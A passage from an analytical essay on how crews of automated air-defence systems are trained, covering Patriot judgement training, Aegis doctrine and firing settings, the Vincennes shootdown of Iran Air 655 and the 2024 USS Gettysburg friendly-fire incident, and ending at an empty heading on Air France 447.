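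The course has five increasingly difficult modules. The soldier studies a series of still radar pictures and a page of facts about the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the unit's own equipment and the time available, then chooses what to do and marks the facts behind the choice. In the first module, the soldier gets feedback after every decision. In the last three, the soldier makes several decisions before getting feedback, and bad decisions lead to disaster in the scenario, after which the soldier can reconsider.

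Experts often disagreed about the right answer, so the researchers asked a panel of four to agree on one for each decision. The program measures how far a soldier's ranking of the options is from the panel's:

score = sum of (soldier's rank − panel's rank)²

Suppose there are five options, and the panel ranks A first, C second and E third. The program gives B and D, which the panel left out, a rank of 4. A soldier who chooses A, C and D, in that order, gets the first two right but puts D third and leaves out E. Each of those two differences adds 1 to the score, for a total of 2. The worst possible score is 26, and 2 is about 8 percent of that. The program labels anything below 20 percent "similar" to the experts' answer, and 50 percent or more "dissimilar".

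The 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the course. Their average marks fell from 76 percent in the first module to between 42 and 53 percent in the last three. This shows that the modules became harder, but not whether the soldiers learned anything.

The evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' own ratings. After the course, they rated their current skill in 11 areas and what it had been before the course, on a scale from 0 to 7. The ratings rose in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six. The average for setting work priorities rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The average for dealing with misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which the researchers did not count as significant.

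These results only weakly support the course. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just finished a course may expect to have improved. None of the participants was a lieutenant, although lieutenants were among the main intended users. The researchers acknowledged that they did not test whether soldiers made better decisions in a real van or an ordinary simulator.

The course also showed that judgement is difficult to assess. Some soldiers disputed the panel's answers, and some pointed out that their own battery's rules required something different. Graves and colleagues thought such arguments could be useful if an instructor was there to discuss them. But an organisation that wants to pass or fail people on their judgement has to decide whose judgement to use as the standard, and Patriot's experts had no agreed method for making decisions.

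### Certificates and simulators

Patriot crews take a series of 12 tests called gunnery tables. A crew must pass at least Table VIII to be operational, but people in the field told Hawley's team that it was really a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares describe one battalion that expected soldiers to pass Table VIII within 180 days of arriving and all 12 tables within 270. They admired how the programme moved from simple battles to hard ones, but thought the deadlines too short to produce experts. They accepted that a unit might need certificates by those dates for its official status reports, but urged commanders not to assume that a certified crew was qualified.

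Commanders had little reason to take this advice. A Patriot battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, and certification is much easier to measure than good judgement. In an interview for *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons (Scharre, 2018), Hawley said that commanders were judged by the number of crews they certified. He called the crews' training setting a "sham environment". He also had doubts about how well simulators could prepare a crew for combat.

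Patriot's history partly supports these doubts. Brooks and colleagues describe a training program built into the system from the start, which let crews practise in the van. It could not pause or replay a battle, gave no feedback on performance, and had so few scenarios that trainees learned where and when the targets would appear. Later simulators were better, and the exercises that Graves and colleagues watched avoided some of these faults by having people change the battle as it ran. But such exercises need skilled staff, and battalions went through them mainly before a deployment, so skills faded in between. Brooks and colleagues applied a standard model of skill decay to the air battle task and concluded that after a period without practice, only a small share of a unit's operators would still perform it successfully.

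In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias ranked second lowest, with an average of 3.0.

The low rank for automation bias could mean that training had reduced it, or that soldiers did not recognise it in themselves. Warrant officers, who knew the system best, seemed more worried about it than the others. This favours the second explanation, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Hawley's team had asked the Army in 2006 to teach crews how the system worked and where it failed, and 13 years later soldiers still ranked this first. The interviews do not show how the Army has trained its crews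 since then.

Three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. Reports conflict on what fired at them, so the incident is not yet evidence about Patriot crews, their training or the automation.

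## How the US Navy trains Aegis crews

Hawley doubted that the Army would ever train Patriot crews well enough, but he thought the Navy had done better with Aegis, a similar weapon. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and it can detect, track and fire at a target without human action. The Navy first deployed it in 1983, and by 2018 more than 80 of its ships carried it. A watch of ten or twelve people runs it from the ship's combat information centre. In 1988 an Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the Navy then spent years studying how to prevent a repeat.

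### Four settings and a ship's own rules

Patriot crews in 2003 could choose between a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Aegis has four settings for firing, which Scharre, in *Army of None*, sets out:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Prepares the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
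| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets set conditions | Can stop the engagement |

The name "Auto SM" is misleading because the operator is still in the loop, meaning that they must approve each engagement. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's air-defence missile. Only in Auto-Special is the operator on the loop, meaning that the system can fire without approval while the operator supervises and can intervene.

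A captain can use different settings for different kinds of track. The crew writes "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the computer treats a particular kind of track. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Other statements deal only with identification. Kahn and colleagues describe one that sends IFF queries to everything in a given area, one that labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and one that removes probable clutter from the screen. A crew can therefore automate the labelling and keep the firing manual, but it may then act on a wrong label, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

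### From the review board to the key

Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis Training and Readiness Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, told Scharre that a ship starts preparing its doctrine months before a deployment. A review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the mission, the intelligence reports and the region. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf needs different rules from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. The board drafts the doctrine statements, and the ship's captain approves them.

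The crew sorts the doctrine statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for times when people can examine each threat. Saturation doctrine is for an attack with more missiles than they can handle, and Galluch grouped his saturation statements so that one button would activate them all. Statements can overlap, so the crew tests beforehand what they do together.

When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the doctrine again to find out whether any local traffic would make the system fire in peacetime. They first disable the weapons with the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. No current can reach the missiles when the key is out, or when it is in and the light is red. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. If a rule would make the system fire at a passing airliner, the crew can discover this safely and rewrite the rule. The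 test covers only the traffic present while it runs, so a rule that passes can still be wrong about an aircraft that arrives later.

The ship then sails with its doctrine switched off. Galluch said he was comfortable going for months in the Gulf with none of it active, as long as he had tested it and could activate it within seconds. He preferred manual control against one or two threats. But if cruise missiles arrived from several directions while a small watch team was also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats, the team would miss some of the missiles.

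Writing and testing its own rules probably teaches an Aegis crew some of what Hawley's team wanted Patriot crews to know about their software.

### Five simulated shots at Dahlgren

Galluch demonstrated the settings in the centre's simulator. He played the ship's captain, and qualified sailors sat at the same consoles they would use at sea. For the first shot, in manual, the sailors worked through the steps aloud, the tactical action officer turned the key to green, and a sailor pressed the button to fire. Scharre timed the process at well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. They then fired a shot in Auto SM.

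In Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch gave the order, though Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back. The missiles launched moments after the light turned green, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red. In a fifth engagement, again in Auto-Special, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the crew to destroy the missile in flight, which they did a few seconds later.

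In Auto-Special, the computer chooses when to fire, but only while someone is deliberately using the key to keep the weapons live. The Patriot launchers' standby status served a similar purpose near Karbala, but at Dahlgren everyone knew that turning the key could release a missile.

The Navy staged this demonstration for a visiting author, using a team from its own training centre, and did not let him record the exact commands. The sailors knew that a shot was coming and that each track was a target, so they did not have to decide whether it was an airliner or a fighter. They were also not tired, frightened or busy with another battle. The exercise shows that a good crew can fire quickly and keep control of the weapon, but not how well an ordinary crew identifies aircraft. In 1988, a crew that handled its weapon competently misidentified an aircraft.

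### Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988, Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's oil trade in the Persian Gulf, and US warships were escorting tankers. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Commanders had since told captains they did not have to be shot at before responding. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the airport at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used.

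The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the fullest account of what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis measured second by second.

On the morning of 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes, under Captain Rogers, was firing at Iranian gunboats after one of them shot at its helicopter. The crew said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an archive of American diplomatic history, places it in Iranian territorial waters.

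At 10.17 local time, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a route towards the ship. The radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable and sent an IFF query. The airliner answered in mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the sailor also saw a reply in mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

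The reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. The sailor's IFF set accepted replies only from one area, and that area did not move with the track he had selected. The area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there had answered, and that the weather had carried its signal unusually far.

The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the commanders. Rogers told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer noticed that the track was climbing slowly, jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

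The ship broadcast warnings on a military distress frequency and an international one. The airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to either. Fogarty also found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment to the floor. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting, but the tapes show that it climbed steadily throughout the flight. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Just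 over seven minutes had passed since the radar first detected it.

The Pentagon's first public account largely matched what the crew believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared that account with Fogarty's findings. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving outside the normal air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor, and more slowly than he had stated.

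Fogarty's timeline does not support Scharre's alternative explanation of the mix-up, that an F-14 took off close to the airliner and the crew confused the two tracks. The next aircraft to leave Bandar Abbas took off about seven minutes after the airliner, almost as the ship was firing its missiles.

### Why the crew saw a fighter

A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist examined why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which the tactical information coordinator, once sure he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit. Crews could also easily have learned from recent experience that an aircraft worth challenging was military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But the ships mainly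 challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. More than a thousand airliners crossed the region every week, and nearly all of them passed without a challenge.

Fogarty also considered a simpler cause for the false reports of descent. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, and others may have heard it as altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his screen. As the aircraft approached, a correct series of distances in miles, such as "eleven, ten, nine", would sound like a descent if heard as thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, although the tapes recorded it at nearly 13,000 feet. Stress makes such a slip more likely, so the two explanations are compatible.

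Poor display design made the errors harder to catch. The large screens could not show changes in altitude, so commanders had to look at a small readout on their own consoles or rely on what they heard. Rogers did not normally use his readout because he thought the operators were better trained to read theirs. Fogarty recommended changing the large screen, and also changing the IFF set so that the area it received signals from would follow the selected track.

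General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, pointed out that the senior air-warfare officer could have seen the correct altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. That officer, who had served on the ship for five years, passed on the report of a dive without checking it, and explained that he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors who gave it. Captain Rogers had the officer sit beside him instead of at his usual post, which went to an officer who had not finished qualifying. This gave Rogers his best adviser, but it removed a check on the reports that reached them both.

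Scharre argues that more automation might have helped. The gun battle did not overwhelm the computer, and in his view, with well-written doctrine, it should not have fired at an aircraft on a commercial route with a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat the case as an example of bias against automation, in a crew trained to be sceptical of the system. Part of their evidence is a 1991 Navy manual, which is too late to show what this crew had learned. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the computer's data.

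The data would have corrected the altitude, but they could not prove that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to distinguish types of aircraft. Iranian military aircraft also used civilian codes and sometimes followed commercial routes. Whether an automatic mode would have fired on Flight 655 depends on the conditions the ship had written for it, but the paragraph on the ship's doctrine is blank in the public version of the inquiry.

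The senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the report that the aircraft was diving might have been pivotal. Crowe believed that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at him during a battle and not answering. If Crowe was right, better training and displays would have changed little, and the Navy would have had to reconsider putting a cruiser in a gun battle beneath an air route.

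The crew of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides some evidence against Crowe's view. Some of its operators read the airliner's civilian code and concluded that the aircraft was a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it. Poor checking seems the best-supported explanation because the evidence for it comes from the tapes rather than from anyone's memory. Expectation and the fight with the gunboats help explain why so few people checked.

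Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, withdrew on Crowe's advice. Carlucci also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy responded to the Stark and Vincennes incidents with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that ran through the 1990s. One part designed displays to support decisions, and the other developed training. Stark's crew had failed to stop a real attack and Vincennes's crew had fired at a harmless aircraft, so training that only made crews slower to shoot would have reduced one danger but increased the other. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) used both incidents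 as model cases for a course on judging an approaching aircraft whose intentions are unclear.

*Stress Exposure Training*, by Driskell and Johnston, describes another method, which prepares trainees for stress because people who learn a task in a quiet classroom may not be able to do it under pressure. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them, for example by narrowing their attention. They then practise specific skills, such as dividing their time between several tasks, and finally use those skills in exercises that gradually add noise, time pressure and distraction. The increase has to be gradual because, in earlier research, stress training worked only when trainees experienced some success.

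Driskell and Johnston cite a pooled analysis in which a related method, stress inoculation training, reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. Therapists developed that method to help patients cope with pain, anger and phobias, so the analysis only indirectly supports using the new version on warships.

Other TADMUS researchers trained whole teams. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment in which he had taken part as a student at the Naval Postgraduate School. Six teams of five fought simulated air battles set in the Gulf region. Each team fought one low-stress and one high-stress battle, then two more. Between the two pairs of battles, two teams learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to offer help. Two others learned this as well, and their tactical action officer also periodically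 summed up the situation for everyone. The remaining two teams received no training, for comparison.

The training improved performance, but Green found no conclusive effect of stress level. The scenarios may not have been stressful enough, or there may have been too few teams to detect a difference. The experiment suggests that the training helped teams in general, but does not show that it protected them from stress. With two teams in each group, one unusually good team could also have affected the result considerably.

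The periodic summaries are meant to give the team a shared picture, so that members need to speak up only when they see something that does not fit it. The risk is that the shared picture is wrong, as it was for most of the team on Vincennes. The officer who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial did what this method asks, but the only response was a raised hand. The method can work only if the leader treats such a remark as a reason to check.

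TADMUS ended with a larger experiment, which *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described while it was still under way. The plan was to compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator with eight that also had a new decision display and TADMUS training. All the participants were experienced officers on a course for future department heads, and each team was to fight four simulated 30-minute battles set in the Persian Gulf.

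Teaching every TADMUS method would have taken about twelve and a half hours. The researchers cut this to five and a half hours, consisting of computer lessons on decision making, a half-hour workshop on teamwork, and two practice battles. They focused on decisions and teamwork and did not make stress management a main subject, although the programme's name includes the word "stress". After the first practice battle, an instructor replayed it on the new display and paused at the difficult moments. After the second, the team's captain led the review, and members had to recall specific things they had done well or badly.

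Expert observers would record whether and when each team took the necessary actions, and would score its teamwork. Questionnaires would measure workload, and a camera would track the tactical action officer's eye movements. Observers had struggled to agree on scores earlier in the programme, much as Patriot's experts disagreed about the right decision, so the researchers redesigned the scoring and retrained the raters. Because the experimental teams had both the display and the training, either could have caused a better result. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, which allowed a partial check.

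Johnston and Paris, who worked at the Navy's training research centre in Orlando, wrote that experiments had shown improvements from stress exposure training, critical-thinking training and training for team leaders. These improvements were measured in exercises and simulators. The experiments could not measure whether crews later shot down fewer friendly or civilian aircraft, because such events are too rare.

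### Courses, practice and certificates

Team Dimensional Training, a teamwork workshop, came closer to use in the fleet than any other part of TADMUS. Researchers tested it in the programme and then adapted it for instructors on board ships. It teaches a crew to review its own performance under four headings: exchanging information, communicating clearly, supporting one another, and showing leadership or initiative. Crews can use it after any exercise without waiting for outside experts.

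Navy ships also run their own training teams. Specialists from ashore train experienced members of the crew, who then teach and assess the people on watch. As in Patriot batteries, the quality of this training depends on how well the instructors are prepared and how much time they have. Galluch's centre oversaw the Aegis training of every qualified officer and enlisted sailor.

Certificates can mislead the Navy as they misled the Army. When Vincennes received its orders for the Gulf, it held the highest readiness rating for training. It left five days later and missed two of the exercises that ships normally completed before joining the force there. The crew made up for some of this on the way, practising in the Philippines how to pick out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic and later taking three tests on the rules for opening fire. Fogarty concluded that the crew was adequately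 trained. Yet he also recommended that the Navy include simulated airliners in its missile exercises, flying close to simulated attackers and sending the proper civilian codes, which would give crews needed practice at deciding not to fire.

### Aegis and Patriot compared

Scharre's main contrast is between two uses of automation. Patriot operators had to trust rules that designers had written years in advance, while an Aegis captain uses the rules to record decisions he or she has already made.

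| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the firing rules | The system's designers | The ship's own officers and senior enlisted sailors |
| Who may activate them | The operators, from a few fixed modes | The captain, or the tactical action officer with the captain's written authority |
| Experience of the person in charge | In the Tornado case, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training | In Galluch's case, 18 years of service and three earlier Aegis ships |

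The difference in experience is real, but the table compares an officer who made a fatal mistake with the head of the Navy's training centre. A fairer comparison would include Rogers, who also commanded an Aegis ship and had an experienced air-warfare officer with him. Both relied on what junior sailors told them. The Navy's arrangement gives the decision to experienced officers, but it does not guarantee that they receive accurate information.

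The Navy's rules alone would not have prevented the Vincennes shootdown, because the captain made the decision and turned the key. The rules help prevent a launch that nobody intends, such as the one Hawley describes near Karbala. They help much less when the crew believes it is under attack, as the Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

Hawley thought the Navy's greatest advantage was that its crews used Aegis regularly. At sea, they follow real traffic every day and learn how well they are doing, while Patriot crews on deployment mostly watch their screens. He described the Navy's senior Aegis officers as "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. Army commanders could have ended up with fewer certified crews if they had made training more demanding.

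A crew that tracks airliners every day gets better at recognising them, but it seldom has to identify an aircraft during a missile attack. Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without another shootdown like that of Flight 655. That record is weak evidence of how crews would perform under attack, because if Galluch's habits were typical, they sailed for much of that time with their doctrine switched off and had little cause to fire at anything. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter by mistake.

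## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of December 2024

Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile hit one jet just after its two aviators ejected, the second narrowly missed the other jet, and nobody died. In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation, overseen by the commander of a different strike group, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times gives the fullest account of it.

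The ship was well prepared on paper. It was the first cruiser to emerge from a years-long modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile at* (2025). It served as air and missile defence commander for the strike group (the carrier and its escorts). Its captain, Justin Hodges, had been in command for 22 months.

### Seven days out of 45

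Gettysburg and Truman had little practice working together. The Navy cut their planned ten-day pre-deployment group exercise to two days because the East Coast had too few oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the ships had to work through a list of events, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

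During the deployment, the two ships spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It arrived in the Red Sea three days before Truman's aircraft first struck the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

Gettysburg had no part in planning that strike. Investigators found that members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared a briefing on air defence, but it went out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and some units never received it.

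### The night of 21 December

The investigation gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, so the shootdown falls on 21 December in its timeline and on 22 December in Yemen.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December | Truman enters the Red Sea |
| 18 December | Gettysburg arrives |
| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | Truman's aircraft take off to strike Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share positions and tracks, is down |
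| 11.25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the first Super Hornet |
| 11.26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at the second |
| About 11.30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

The Houthis hit back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Hodges so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. The carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

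As the defending aircraft flew back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in Gettysburg's combat information center. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter. The early-warning aircraft overhead had a radar fault, and the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

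The first Super Hornet was a tanker. Its crew watched the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone they had been looking for, until it turned towards them. The cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds after the first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). That jet was behind the tanker and had just taken fuel from it. Its pilot lit the afterburners and was about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed about 100 feet away. The cruiser was close to firing on a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

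At 11.25, the strike group's lawyer was the first member of its staff to notice friendly tracks where the group had identified a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the staff's officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Only the first minute and a half of that delay could have affected the second shot. Investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so a prompt order might still have failed. Somebody on the cruiser, not the staff, saved the third jet.

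### What the screens showed and what the crew concluded

In 2003, a Patriot missile system's computer labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile. The equipment on Gettysburg made the smaller error of showing the Super Hornets as "unknown", and people in the combat information center concluded that they were cruise missiles.

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the jets as friendly. IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old replies, sometimes it did not show replies in the current encrypted mode, and sometimes it failed to match a reply to its track. Friendly aircraft report their own positions over Link 16, which the ship had lost repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The three-hour outage had ended, but investigators listed a problem with these position reports among the ship's deficiencies at the time of the shootdown. The Aviationist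 writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' inclusion of these faults among the circumstances.

Crew members who know that their IFF is faulty should draw a much weaker conclusion from silence. Suppose that an enemy missile never answers a query. If a healthy set gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friend:

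100% ÷ 2% = 50

If a faulty set gets a reply from only half of them, silence is just twice as likely from a missile:

100% ÷ 50% = 2

These rates are invented, and the real failure rate that night is not public. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch that had just come on duty did not know about the fault. The watch therefore had no reason to discount the silence. The belief that all the friendly aircraft had landed then ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation.

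Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes the same finding as over-reliance on the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, since the crew took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that no friendly aircraft was there. The crew also had "multiple data points" suggesting that the jets were friendly, though press accounts do not list them.

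The Aegis system does not seem to have fired automatically. Accounts of the investigation consistently say the captain decided to fire, and none mentions Auto-Special, the setting in which the computer can launch by itself. But they do not name the setting in use, and the redactions leave some doubt. If the crew did approve the shots, as seems likely, requiring human approval gave the jets little protection, because the crew relied on the same incomplete information as the computer.

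### Forceful backup

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the duty of subordinates to challenge a doubtful decision and keep pressing until someone addresses the doubt. The officer on Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner got only a raised hand in reply. The shout of "abort" on Gettysburg was closer to forceful backup, but it came after the cruiser had fired two missiles.

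Investigators thought that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". These people had also been trained and certified in forceful backup, according to the investigators, so the Navy could not blame a missing course. The investigators' explanation, quoted by Task & Purpose, was that weak cohesion among the commanders and staff, made worse by the lack of joint training, had led to ineffective and informal communication.

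Another, simpler obstacle was probably that sailors lacked grounds for challenging the captain. A sailor who did not know when the jets were due back, or that the IFF was faulty, would have seen an unknown contact heading for the ship during a missile attack and had little reason to object. Investigators found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Practice in speaking up would not have given the team the missing facts, but a proper handover between watches or a role in planning might have.

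Tiredness may have made this harder. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that some people on the cruiser had been on watch for more than nine hours, and that the group had spent several of those hours defending itself. Those who had just come on duty had to work out the situation while aircraft were returning, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process before taking over.

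### The Navy's verdict

The investigators judged that "the decision to shoot was wrong" given all the information available to the captain. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", a harsher verdict than US Central Command reached on the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

The War Zone reports that people did not properly pass word of the system failures up the chain of command, but the investigators held that the captain could have understood and acted on both the faulty equipment and his watch team's weak proficiency. On that reasoning, much of his failure came in the days before the shootdown, when he still had time to ask questions. That seems fairer than judging him only on how he handled an unknown track with perhaps a minute to decide.

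His superiors had more control than he did over the short exercise and the long separation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its combat proficiency. A commander might reasonably accept a shortened exercise, an unreliable data link or a ship newly back with its group, but Gettysburg had all three at once, as well as a faulty IFF. Wikoff thought an accurate assessment would have prompted more questioning and better backup.

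The public cannot tell what the Navy did about the people involved. The Navy blacked out all names and punishments in the investigation. A senior official told reporters that "accountability actions were taken" and said he felt no obligation to publish them. Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, and *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025) reports that officials said he left on schedule. Some reports say the Navy relieved him, but the Navy uses that word for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals.

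Secrecy had already caused trouble inside the strike group. Accounts the aircrew had shared with squadron mates appeared on social media, and investigators found that the aviators were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so they could change their practices.

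### What the Navy changed

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. An official told The War Zone that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue." The Navy discovered this during a war in which more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part, so crews had been relying on the faulty software in combat.

The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare, and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from accidents reach future training. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

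The software repairs address a known fault, and engineers can test whether they work. The training measures are harder to assess. It is unclear whether any of them gives escorts more days at sea with their carriers, which is what Gettysburg most obviously lacked. More days would require oilers and crews, and in December 2025 the Navy had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea.

### After nearly 30 years without a repeat

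Scharre was right about the Aegis record when he wrote in 2018, but the Gettysburg case weakens the natural inference that the Navy had learned how to prevent another Vincennes. As in the Vincennes case, a crew under attack mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat and fired without adequate checks. Nobody died this time, but only because two aviators ejected in time, a missile missed by 100 feet and one person shouted.

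A defender of the Navy could reply that one failure in heavy combat does not refute a long record. If each of the roughly 200 attempted Houthi attacks counts as an occasion on which a Navy crew might have fired on a friendly aircraft, Gettysburg's error is one in 200, which gives this reply some support. But one event is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 8,000 to one in 36, and it assumes that the attacks were independent and equally risky, which they were not. Many probably happened with no friendly aircraft nearby.

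The same caution applies to the long record, because Aegis crews rarely faced missile attacks while building it. Combat conditions don't excuse much either, since crews train for them, and the investigators still called the shootdown preventable.

The record of the other warships is a better argument for the Navy's methods. If the IFF fault was as widespread as officials said, many crews fought with the same fault, yet in January 2025 American Homefront Project described the Gettysburg shootdown as the first friendly-fire incident in decades. Some of those crews may have been lucky or had fewer friendly jets nearby. But the comparison suggests that a faulty IFF was not enough to cause a shootdown, and that Gettysburg's lack of time with its strike group contributed. If so, the skill that Scharre admired was real, but a crew could lose much of it within one deployment.

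## Airline pilots and the skills that autopilots leave unused

Airline pilots fly every week, so they get far more regular practice than a missile crew. But the autopilot flies most of each trip, and pilots may spend only a few minutes flying by hand, around take-off and landing. Airlines use regular simulator sessions to maintain the skills that pilots don't use on these trips. In 2009 an Air France crew had to take over from the autopilot in a situation their sessions had not covered, and all 228 people on board died.

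### Air France 447

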